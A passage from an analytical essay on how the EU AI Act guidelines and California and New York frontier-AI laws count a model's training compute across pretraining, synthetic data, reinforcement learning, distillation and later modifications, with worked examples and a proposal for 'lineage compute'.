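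People can't defeat purpose tests by waiting, and the tests cover unexpected methods such as the joint venture built from a $3,000 company. But purpose is hard to prove. After *Ratzlaf*, prosecutors lost cases in which the splitting was beyond dispute because one element of the defendants' state of mind was missing. Purpose tests also give honest people less warning. A seller who relied on the FTC's 2003 advice about dividends had a firm answer until the agency withdrew it.

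A relationship test doesn't require proof of motive, but whoever applies it must understand the activity well enough to judge which parts depend on one another. Even after decades of issuing permits, the EPA couldn't reduce that judgment to a clear rule.

These difficulties explain why the laws tend to combine tests. The cash rules use a one-day period for routine reports and keep the purpose offence for people who work around it. The merger rules use a control test, and apply a purpose test when control has moved. Combining tests also lets a drafter decide who must prove the doubtful point. Prosecutors must prove a depositor's purpose. A company with two offerings less than 30 days apart must prove that each one qualifies for its exemption. Once three years separate two changes at a factory, anyone who wants to add them together needs evidence to overcome the presumption that they are separate.

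The nuclear treaties set time windows but have no such purpose test. One would have made it harder for a state to wait six seconds and fire again, but each government would have had to prove the other's motives. Even in domestic law, where courts can compel witnesses and documents, a purpose test makes a time window less certain. A company that waits 31 days between two securities offerings can be confident that the gap is long enough, but it may still have to explain why it waited.

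## What AI laws count as a model's training compute

The AI laws of the European Union, California and New York each set a threshold, rather than a cap, for the compute used to train one model. They have none of the time windows or purpose tests that banking and merger law use against splitting. Their reach therefore depends on which operations count as training that model, and on whether a model that someone trains further is still the same model. The European Commission has answered both questions in some detail, in guidelines that do not bind AI companies. The American laws leave much more open.

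### The European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP

Article 51(2) of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The article does not define "cumulative". Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, counts the computation used for all activities and methods "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

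The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission reads these passages. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. Their general rule is that a provider, meaning the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market, should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities.

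The Commission also goes beyond the recital, which covers compute only up to deployment. The Commission expects a provider below the threshold to keep track of its compute throughout the model's life, including after release. If the total later passes 10²⁵ FLOP, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. A company that crossed the threshold only through updates after release could argue in court that the recital doesn't support counting the compute for those updates.

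The broad count applies only when deciding whether a model presents systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most advanced models. For other models, "training compute" means only the compute that directly contributes to changes in the weights. The Commission uses this narrower count for a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP. A model above that threshold normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even at 10²⁴ FLOP.

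The European Commission still had the 2025 text on its website in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July, mainly postpones duties for high-risk AI systems. The summary in the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no change to the compute threshold.

The Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Later that month, its AI Office sent companies the first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests, one about safety and security and one about copyright and summaries of training data. Neither seems to have concerned how companies count compute, so the counting rules remain largely untested.

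### What the Commission counts and leaves out

The European Commission considers a complete list of what counts as training compute impossible because training methods change too quickly, so it gives examples. For synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, a provider must count the forward passes that generated it, including those for data it discarded. If a provider generates 100 such samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100.

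Generating samples that are later discarded can take more compute than everything else combined. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters generates 10 trillion tokens, and its developer trains a model of the same size on the best trillion. At two operations per parameter for each token, generating the tokens takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training on the selected trillion takes 0.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If only the selected tokens counted, generation would add 0.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to the total.

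A provider need not count compute spent on failed experiments in synthetic data generation if it discards the results. The Commission excludes this compute because the experiments improve the model only through what people learn from them. The distinction makes sense, but a provider has some control over how its work is classified. If it generates one large batch of data and selects a tenth for training, all of the compute counts. If it instead generates ten separate batches and trains on one, it could describe the other nine as failed experiments.

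The Commission also excludes compute that generated publicly accessible synthetic data, because a provider may be unable to tell such data from other public material. That reason doesn't apply to a company that published the data itself. In the example above, publishing the 10 trillion tokens would apparently remove 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP from the company's total. It would also give the data to competitors, which may be enough to deter a company from publishing to avoid a reporting duty, but perhaps not to avoid a cap.

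Reinforcement learning does not appear by name in the Commission's annex on training compute, and a provider has to work out the answer from the general rules. In the earlier illustration, this stage took 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP:

| Part of the reinforcement learning stage | FLOP | Treatment under the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the weights | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Counted, as a direct contribution to the weights |
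| Writing the text to learn from | 0.4 × 10²⁴ | Probably counted, as private synthetic data |
| Running the reference model | 0.4 × 10²⁴ | Probably counted, under the general rule |

The annex excludes the compute for training auxiliary models, such as reward models, which score the main model's outputs. It doesn't mention the compute for running a reward model during training, though the general rule seems to include it. These uncertainties can determine whether a model's total exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. A company that used 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its other stages would reach 9.7 × 10²⁴ if it counted only the weight changes, and 1.05 × 10²⁵ if it counted the whole stage.

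When a provider distills a teacher model into a student model, it counts the compute used to train the student and, if the teacher's outputs stay private, the compute used to generate them. It does not count the compute used to train the teacher. The European Commission repeats this in its published answers to companies' questions. A student can therefore learn from a teacher trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP without any of that compute counting toward the student's total.

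The exclusion applies even if the teacher and the student are the same model. In that case, the provider should probably count the pretraining once, as the model's own training, and not add it again for the teacher. A literal reading would let a provider generate data with its own model, train the model further on that data, and drop the original pretraining from the count. The Commission can hardly have meant that, since the pretraining also contributed directly to the weights.

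Unlike with distillation, the European Commission requires a provider that merges the weights of several models, or starts training from existing weights, to include the compute that trained those weights. If the merged models share a base model, a simple sum would count the base's training compute several times, and the Commission's guidelines don't explain how to handle this.

Providers may also leave out evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour), and exploratory research that leads only to better training methods. This work may be essential to a good model. A company might use a lot of compute on trial runs, learn from them how to train efficiently, and count only the final run.

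### Estimates within 30 per cent

The European Commission lets a provider calculate its compute from the model's design, from the hardware or in any other way. It doesn't require the two figures that Erben and colleagues had recommended. The provider must judge its estimate to be accurate to within 30 per cent and document its assumptions.

A 30 per cent margin is wide for a threshold. The company with four training stages used 1.283 × 10²⁵ FLOP in all. If it had estimated 9.9 × 10²⁴, the estimate would have been below the threshold, even though the true figure was within 30 per cent of it. The estimate has to reflect the company's best judgement, so the company can't deliberately pick a low number. But an honest company can exceed the threshold by more than a quarter without knowing it. Under a cap, the same margin would make it uncertain whether a total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ was lawful.

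The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

FLOP = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × average utilisation

One of the Commission's examples is an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours to train. At a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second per chip and 50 per cent utilisation, that is about 10²³ FLOP. Operations count equally at any numerical precision, so a company can't reduce its total by using lower-precision numbers, even though they make training cheaper.

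The two methods can disagree when developers recompute intermediate results. To save memory, developers often delete these results during the forward pass and compute them again for the backward pass. If they recompute everything, the work rises from about six operations per parameter for each token to about eight. The Commission excludes the repeated work, so in that case a figure based on everything the chips did would be about a third higher unless the provider subtracted it.

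The guidelines also give the familiar formula of 6 × parameters × tokens for large dense models, but their definition of "large" appears to contain a mistake. They require the number of parameters to be significantly larger than a twelfth of the number of input tokens. The test should use the model's width instead of its parameter count, as in the work by Kaplan and colleagues. A model with 100 billion parameters easily passes the Commission's test at 131,072 tokens, since a twelfth of that is about 10,900, yet the formula can miss more than half of the operations at that length. A provider that trained mainly on such long texts would need a fuller formula to stay within the 30 per cent margin.

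### Further training by the same company

Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run. Everything the provider does to the model afterwards, or has someone else do on its behalf, belongs to the same model. *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the final guidelines with the draft by the law firm Orrick, notes that this includes fine-tuning. The original provider's later version is still the same model, however much further compute goes into it.

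The company in the example must therefore add together the compute from its four stages, which puts its model over the threshold. It does not matter when or where each stage took place, or under what name the company sells the result. The rule depends on whether the stages descend from one pretraining run and on who did the work or had it done.

The European Commission says it defines a model this broadly because it found it hard to separate changes that matter from changes that don't. Companies keep making small changes after release, and sometimes market a heavily retrained version as a new model. The EPA had a similar difficulty with changes at a factory. For now, the Commission treats every version that one provider derives from the same large pretraining run as one model, to provide legal certainty.

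Updates after release keep adding to the total, with no end date. Suppose a company releases a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and uses another 4 × 10²³ each year to update it. The total passes 10²⁵ during the third year, and the company must then notify the Commission. It can also try to show that the model no longer matches the most advanced ones, because the Commission expects the threshold for "high-impact capabilities" to rise over time.

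The broad definition of a model that makes it harder to split training compute sometimes helps the provider. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission acknowledges that this grace period can still apply to a release today if the release descends from an old enough pretraining run. Outsiders may not be able to check whether it applies, because that can depend on unpublished details of the training.

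The count of training compute presumably restarts when a company begins a new large pretraining run from fresh weights. If the company uses an older model to write the training data, the compute used to write the data counts, but the compute used to train the older model doesn't.

### The one-third rule for other companies

An unrelated company that modifies the model, however, becomes the provider of the modified version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute for the modification as an indication of such a change.

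The limit is a proportion because the compute needed for a given modification grows with the size of the model. Training on a trillion additional tokens takes ten times as much compute for a model with 100 billion parameters as for one with 10 billion. With a fixed limit, the same modification could therefore fall below the limit for a small model and above it for a large one.

In the earlier example, a company pretrains a model with 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and publishes the weights. Suppose a second company then spends 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP on continued pretraining. This is more than a third of the original compute (2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP), so the second company becomes the provider of its version. Because it started from existing weights, it must also count the compute that trained them. That brings its total to 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the threshold for systemic risk. This result follows from combining the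 guidelines' two rules, although the guidelines discuss in detail only modifications of models that already present systemic risk.

The outcome changes if the first company does more of the work. The next table gives the compute in units of 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Original training | Modification | Share of original | Total | Who must notify on the basis of compute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 | 3.6, by another company | 50% | 10.8 | The second company |
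| 9.0 | 2.7, by another company | 30% | 11.7 | Nobody |
| 9.0 | 2.7, by the original company | 30% | 11.7 | The original company |
| 9.0 | 2.7, by a contractor for the original company | 30% | 11.7 | The original company |

In the second row, the original provider counts only 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP because it neither made the modification nor had it made on its behalf. The other company used less than a third of that amount, so it isn't presumed to be a provider. This gap can arise whenever the original model used between 7.5 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission could still designate such a model as presenting systemic risk for other reasons.

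A series of modifications makes the gap wider. The guidelines refer to the compute for "the modification" and don't explain whether to add up several modifications by one company. In the example, two rounds of 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP would each use 30 per cent of the original model's compute, or 60 per cent together. If a third company carries out the second round, it could also claim that its "original" is the modified model, which took 1.17 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total. Its limit would then be 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A chain of unrelated companies could keep modifying the model indefinitely without any of them reaching a third.

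It can also be unclear who has carried out a modification. Many companies let customers fine-tune a model through an online service without handing over the weights. The Commission suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor in such cases. If that makes the service's owner the modifier, the compute for its customers' fine-tuning would count toward the owner's total.

If a modifier can't be expected to know how much compute the original model took to train and can't estimate it, the Commission replaces the limit with a third of one of its general thresholds. The limit becomes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original model presents systemic risk, and about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

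This fallback usually works against the modifier. In the second row of the table, the limit was 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP because the company knew the original model's training compute. If it hadn't, the limit would have been about 90 times lower, and the company would have become a provider. A company that becomes a provider this way also needs a total that includes the figure it doesn't know.

### Small changes with large effects

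Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour sharply with far less than a third of the original compute. For example, it can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, or teach the model a specialised skill. A test based on a share of compute does not account for such changes.

For large models, the limit is also high in absolute terms. If the original model took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, another company could use 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to modify it and stay below one third. A model trained from scratch with that much compute would exceed the threshold for systemic risk.

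The European Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy and treats the one-third figure as only an indicative criterion for a "significant change". Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a law firm's account, also describes the test as a case-by-case assessment in which exceeding a third only creates a presumption. A small but drastic fine-tuning run could therefore make a company a provider. The Commission is less cautious in its published questions and answers, where it says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", which it identifies with using more than a third of the compute. A company that relied on those answers would reasonably think itself exempt after such a run.

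The Commission's reasoning also suggests that the original provider is responsible for smaller changes. One of its grounds for the rule is that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a modification above a third will change the systemic risk. This implies that the provider should foresee more of what smaller modifications can do and cover them in its own risk assessment. This division of labour is reasonable for models above 10²⁵ FLOP, but the original provider of a model at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP has no duty to assess systemic risk.

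A company that becomes a provider by modifying an ordinary general-purpose model must document only the modification and the data it used, not the whole model. If the original model presented systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too, and the company must notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the limit today, but more to reach it as companies use more compute on them.

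### American thresholds of 10²⁶ operations

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to a "frontier model", a broadly capable model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. Unlike the AI Act, it explicitly counts integer operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model.

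That sentence names reinforcement learning, which settles a question the European guidelines leave to inference. It doesn't mention synthetic data, distillation or merging. A developer could argue that generating synthetic data is preparation for training, so the compute it uses falls outside the definition. A regulator could answer that a model learning from its own outputs can't train without first generating them. The regulator's argument is stronger for reinforcement learning than for a data set that another model generated months earlier.

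Duties under California's law also depend on who used the compute. They fall on a developer that has itself used, or intends to use, enough to meet the definition. Suppose one company pretrains a model with 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations and an unrelated company adds 3.6 × 10²⁵. The total is 1.08 × 10²⁶, but on the natural reading neither company is a frontier developer. Under the one-third rule, the second company would have to count both amounts.

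New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally went further than California's law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from one of these if the distilled model's compute cost exceeded $5 million, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

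The distillation clause covered a student model because of its link to a frontier model, without adding the teacher's compute to the student's. The $5 million floor was meant to leave out small projects. A student that cost $6 million would have counted as a frontier model however few operations its training took. Another student of the same teacher could have performed almost as well and been left out because it cost $4 million.

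The original act also added up spending across models. Its duties applied to developers that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. A developer with one ordinary frontier model had already spent that much on it, so the sum mattered mainly for developers whose only frontier models were distilled. If each distilled model took $6 million of compute, a developer would have crossed the threshold with its 17th, at a total of $102 million.

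Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She objected in a memorandum that the act would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It drops the distillation clause and the cost threshold, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

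New York's amended RAISE Act adopts California's definition of covered models, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It now covers a distilled model only if the model's own training reaches 10²⁶ operations. The heaviest duties now depend on whether the developer's revenue meets a $500 million threshold, rather than on its spending on compute, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

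Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the amended act. The department might use it to explain how developers should count compute. It is more doubtful that the department could bring distilled models back under the act, since the legislature removed the clause that covered them.

Earlier American measures used the same figure of 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report on models above that figure, or above 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order did not list the stages to count, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. A Commerce Department rule of January 2025 would have restricted exports of the weights of unpublished models at the 10²⁶ threshold, but the department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the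 rule.

The third was SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Fine-tuning such a model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a separate covered model.

That second threshold is close to the European one-third rule for a model originally trained with 10²⁶ operations, since a third of that is 3.3 × 10²⁵. The two diverge for larger models because SB 1047 used a fixed number. For a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a one-third rule would set the threshold at about 1.7 × 10²⁶, more than five times the bill's figure. A fixed threshold measures how much compute the modifier uses, and a proportional one measures that compute relative to the original training, but neither measures how much the model's capabilities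 change.

The final table compares how the main texts treat each kind of compute when one developer does all the work. "Not addressed" means the definition does not expressly include or exclude the item.

| Compute spent on | EU guidelines (2025, current) | California SB 53 (in force) and New York as amended (from 2027) | New York as first passed (2025, replaced) | California SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) |
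|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counted | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Continued pretraining | Counted | Counted if a material modification | Not addressed | Separate threshold for changes to a covered model |
| Fine-tuning | Counted | Counted | Not addressed | Separate threshold for changes to a covered model |
| Reinforcement learning: changing the weights | Counted | Counted | Not addressed | Not addressed |
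| Reinforcement learning: writing the text | Probably counted | Probably counted | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Training a reward model | Excluded | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Writing private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Counted | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Writing public synthetic data | Excluded | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
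| Training a distillation teacher | Excluded | Not addressed | Not added, but separate cost test for the student | Not addressed |
| Training the models in a merger | Counted | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Evaluations and failed experiments | Excluded | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |

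## Repeated training of the same weights

The European guidelines and California's law both add the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the compute used for pretraining. The technical reason is that training stores its results in the weights, and each later stage starts from those weights. A company that fine-tunes a model with a thousandth of the original compute still benefits from all the original compute.

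Reinforcement learning needs a pretrained model to work on, because an untrained one almost never produces an answer that earns a reward. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* measured how strongly the results of reinforcement learning depend on the earlier training. The researchers pretrained small models on human chess games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning about positions, and then applied reinforcement learning on puzzles with a single best solution. For a given amount of reinforcement learning, models that had learned to predict human moves better in pretraining also solved more puzzles, with a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.99. Models that had seen more games also improved faster. The researchers found a similar pattern in a billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics. Commercial models are far larger, so the exact relationship may not carry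 over to them.

### Lineage compute

Lineage compute is the sum of the compute of every training stage in the chain that led to a model's current weights:

lineage compute = compute of the latest stage + lineage compute of the weights it started from

The first pretraining run starts from random numbers, which have a lineage compute of zero. For the company with four training stages, the sum is 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP after pretraining, 10.8 × 10²⁴ after continued pretraining, 10.83 × 10²⁴ after fine-tuning and 12.83 × 10²⁴ after reinforcement learning.

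The formula doesn't include dates, because weights are a file of numbers that doesn't change in storage. Suppose the company finishes pretraining, waits 13 months and then carries out the other three stages. A rule that counted only the last 12 months of compute would give 5.63 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, although the lineage compute would still be 12.83 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Developers do train new models from the weights of older ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek made V3.2-Exp from a checkpoint, or saved copy of the weights, of its earlier model V3.1-Terminus, according to 52nlp's *DeepSeek V3.2 Exp技术报告英中对照版* (2025), a bilingual copy of the company's report. DeepSeek continued the pretraining and then carried out post-training, which consists of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The lineage compute of V3.2-Exp therefore includes all the compute used to produce the older checkpoint.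 A developer can usually document this lineage, because a run has to load its starting weights from a particular file.

### Three kinds of work in reinforcement learning

Pretraining needs only one formula, but reinforcement learning combines generating attempts at a task, scoring them and updating the weights. If another AI model does the scoring, the count is roughly:

FLOP ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens generated
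+ 2 × grader's parameters × tokens the grader reads and writes
+ 6 × parameters × tokens trained on

A reference model, like the one in the four-stage example, adds another two operations per parameter for each token.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes this work at a large scale. In each training step, the larger of its two models, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, made 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks, or about 25,000 attempts totaling 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens. The model uses 42 billion parameters for each token, so generating the attempts and updating the weights took roughly 0.9 to 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP per step.

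An attempt at a software task also contains text that the model didn't write, such as the output of a test program. Training rewards or penalizes only the tokens the model wrote, but the forward and backward passes run over the whole text. A developer that counted only those tokens would therefore undercount the compute used in the update.

Generating the attempts accounted for 43.8 per cent of the cost of Pro's reinforcement learning, updating the weights for 43.5 per cent and grading for 12.7 per cent. By the formula, generation should take a third as many operations as the update. Its share of the cost was about as large partly because chips work less efficiently when they write text one token at a time, and partly because Xiaomi discarded some of the text. A regulator who converted all the chip-hours into FLOP at the utilisation typical of pretraining would therefore overestimate the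 operations performed.

### Discarded attempts

A failed attempt usually still contributes to training. Xiaomi's method compares the reward for each attempt with the average for its group of 16. If four attempts succeed and earn 1, and twelve fail and earn 0, the average is 0.25. The successes are 0.75 above the average and the failures 0.25 below it. The update makes answers like the successes more likely and answers like the failures less likely, so all 16 attempts belong in the count.

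If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, there is nothing to compare. Xiaomi's system normally drops such groups after generating them. The cost of doing so depends on how many groups survive:

| Share of groups kept | Generation, per token trained on | Update | Total | Undercount if only kept attempts count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 × parameters | 6 × parameters | 8 × parameters | None |
| 50% | 4 × parameters | 6 × parameters | 10 × parameters | 20% |
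| 25% | 8 × parameters | 6 × parameters | 14 × parameters | 43% |

The dropped groups should count, even though no update used them, because the developer had to generate them to find out which tasks were worth training on. The European Commission's example of a provider that generates 100 samples and keeps 10 rests on the same reasoning. If discarded attempts didn't count, a developer could also generate an enormous number, train only on the best and report a small total.

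It is less clear whether to count the extra computation from interrupted attempts. Some of Xiaomi's attempts take so long that the system pauses them to update the weights, then resumes them. The updated model must then reprocess the text so far, at two operations per parameter for each token. The European guidelines exclude calculations that a developer repeats to save memory, but reprocessing text with changed weights isn't quite a repetition, so a rule would have to specify whether it counts.

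### Environments, graders and monitoring

The model makes its attempts in an environment, such as a code repository with tests or a simulated office program. Most of this software runs on ordinary processors, and its operations don't use the model's weights. There is a reasonable case for excluding these operations, because a regulator would have trouble counting them and their number indicates little about how much the model has learned.

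That exclusion shouldn't cover AI models that work inside the environment. Xiaomi used a fine-tuned version of MiMo-V2.6 as the grader for its general office tasks. If a rule exempted everything in the environment, a developer could leave a large grader's operations out of the total by labeling the grader as part of the environment.

Preparing environments is harder to classify. Before training on a coding task, Xiaomi had one AI agent attempt it four times and a second agent check whether the tests had judged the attempts correctly. This improves the training material, much as filtering improves synthetic data, but the model is not trained on the attempts themselves. A rule could exclude the attempts from the compute total at little risk, as long as it counted any that the developer later used for training.

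Counting monitoring compute toward a cap would do harm, because a developer close to the limit could gain room for training by switching off its monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that monitoring the company's models for dangerous behaviour takes roughly 20 per cent as much compute as the inference being monitored, though this varies a lot between workloads. In the four-stage example, generation took 0.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so monitoring it would take about 0.08 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

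### How large post-training has become

Until about September 2024, most language models received roughly 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. Post-training's share was even smaller for DeepSeek-V3. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a total of 2.788 million GPU hours (hours of work by one chip) for training, of which post-training took 5,000, or about 0.2 per cent. DeepSeek also used its R1 models to teach V3 to reason, and the 5,000 hours don't appear to include the training of R1.

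A year later, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reported a post-training budget of more than 10 per cent of the cost of pretraining. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase the compute for the new reasoning techniques tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1 per cent of pretraining compute would match it in eight months. Epoch AI therefore did not expect the rapid growth to last much more than a year.

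A training stage's share of the cost can be very different from its share of the FLOP. Xiaomi pretrained MiMo-V2.6-Pro on 30 trillion tokens, which took about 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual formula. If its reinforcement learning lasted about 30 steps, the number in Xiaomi's timeline of the run, generation and updates took 2.7 to 3.7 × 10²² FLOP, less than half a per cent of the pretraining compute. Discarded attempts, grading and attention over very long texts would raise the figure, though probably not above a few per cent.

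Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on this reinforcement learning. Xiaomi doesn't give the cost of pretraining, but DeepSeek-V3 needed 180,000 GPU hours per trillion tokens, at an assumed price of $2 an hour. At that rate, pretraining on 30 trillion tokens would cost $10.8 million, about four times as much as the reinforcement learning. The comparison is rough because the two companies used different models and possibly different chips. Still, a training stage can take a large part of the budget while adding little to the number of operations counted under a cap.

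American developers mostly keep the training compute figures for their leading 2026 models secret. OpenAI said it built GPT-6 Astra, released in September, with its largest training run to date, on more than 100,000 GPUs (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). This fits Epoch AI's forecast that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5. But OpenAI's posts on Astra's development don't give the number of operations or their division between training stages. Even Xiaomi, which is unusually open about reinforcement learning, doesn't give a token count for its "mid-training" between pretraining and fine-tuning.

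### Should every FLOP count the same?

Adding up lineage compute gives all training stages equal weight, which may be misleading. GPT-5 outperformed its predecessor GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, but Epoch AI believes that OpenAI trained it with less compute. OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model. If Epoch is right, a cap set between the two totals would have prohibited GPT-4.5 but allowed the stronger GPT-5.

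Epoch AI estimates that newer post-training techniques let a developer cut pretraining by a factor of about ten without losing performance. In its example, a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of older post-training performs as well as one with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the newer kind. The factor varies by test, and Epoch AI calls it a rough estimate from limited data. The comparison covers only the final training run. When experiments are included, OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5.

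A law could respond by giving post-training a higher weight, for example by counting each FLOP as ten. But the right weight changes as developers do more post-training. Epoch AI judged that tripling post-training was at least as useful as tripling pretraining. If a developer spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training, tripling post-training costs an extra $4 million and tripling pretraining costs an extra $400 million, so a dollar of post-training is worth about 100 dollars of pretraining. It is worth about ten dollars if the developer spends $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training, and one dollar if the developer spends equal amounts on both.

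The choice of weight would soon matter more than the cap. The company in the example used 2.03 × 10²⁴ FLOP for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Giving that compute a weight of ten raises the company's total from 1.28 × 10²⁵ to 3.1 × 10²⁵, and a weight of 100 raises it to about 2.1 × 10²⁶.

The returns to reinforcement learning also level off. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes them with an S-shaped curve that approaches an upper limit:

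share of the possible gain = 1 / (1 + (midpoint / compute)^B)

The midpoint is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, the model makes 91 per cent of the gain at ten times the midpoint and 99 per cent at a hundred times. The first tenfold increase beyond the midpoint adds 41 percentage points, and the next adds only 8.

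Xiaomi's results show how much a small amount of reinforcement learning can improve a model. MiMo-V2.6-Pro's score on DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks, rose from 58.4 to 72.6 during reinforcement learning, and the smaller Flash model's rose from 48.7 to 65.7. Half a per cent more pretraining seems very unlikely to have added 14 points. But the previous Pro model scored only 19.0, so most of the improvement between the two versions came before reinforcement learning began. Nobody can say how many of the last 14 points are due to reinforcement learning alone, because it started from a model that was already good at these tasks.

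Even the direction of the adjustment can depend on what the test measures. In the chess experiments, reinforcement learning clearly improved the chance of solving a puzzle on the first try. When the larger models had 16 tries, reinforcement learning helped little and sometimes did slight harm, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute. A regulator worried about cyberattacks might care more about success over several tries, because an attacker can often try again.

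Equal counting is still the better basis for a cap. Two people can count FLOPs in the same way, while weighting them by training stage would need constant revision and would give developers a reason to argue over what each stage is called. But a fixed cap becomes looser as post-training improves. Developers will also use their allowance where it helps most. In a model that the chess researchers fitted to their results, the best share of total compute for reinforcement learning rose from about 20 to 28 per cent as the budget grew. Legislators who want a cap to hold capability steady would have to lower it periodically.

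### Abandoned runs

Lineage compute leaves out any run whose weights the developer discards. For example, Xiaomi compared two reinforcement-learning runs, one that trained the model's router and one that kept it frozen. The router decides which of the model's many sub-networks handle each token. In the first run, it was sending far too many tokens to a few sub-networks within 20 steps. Xiaomi froze the router for its main training run. The first run informed that decision, but lineage compute excludes it because none of its weights went into the released model.

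Leaving such runs out greatly reduces the total. Most of OpenAI's computing capacity in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. A cap on lineage compute therefore limits what goes into one model but not most of a company's research.

Compute is harder to count when a company trains several versions and keeps the best. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an openly documented model, explains that the developers ran each stage of post-training several times with different settings, because there is little theory to predict which will work. Suppose a company pretrains a model with 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, does ten reinforcement-learning runs of 0.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP each from the same weights, and releases the best result. The released model's lineage compute is 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the company has used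 12.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total.

The count includes discarded attempts within a run but excludes nine discarded runs out of ten, because the two kinds of selection differ in scale. A reinforcement-learning system chooses among thousands of attempts at every step, and those choices shape each change to the weights. Picking one of ten finished runs is a single choice, which can pass much less information into the model. Counting all ten would also discourage developers from comparing versions for safety. The exclusion carries some risk, since a developer with enough money could still gain something by training hundreds of versions.

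### Checkpoints and models with a common base

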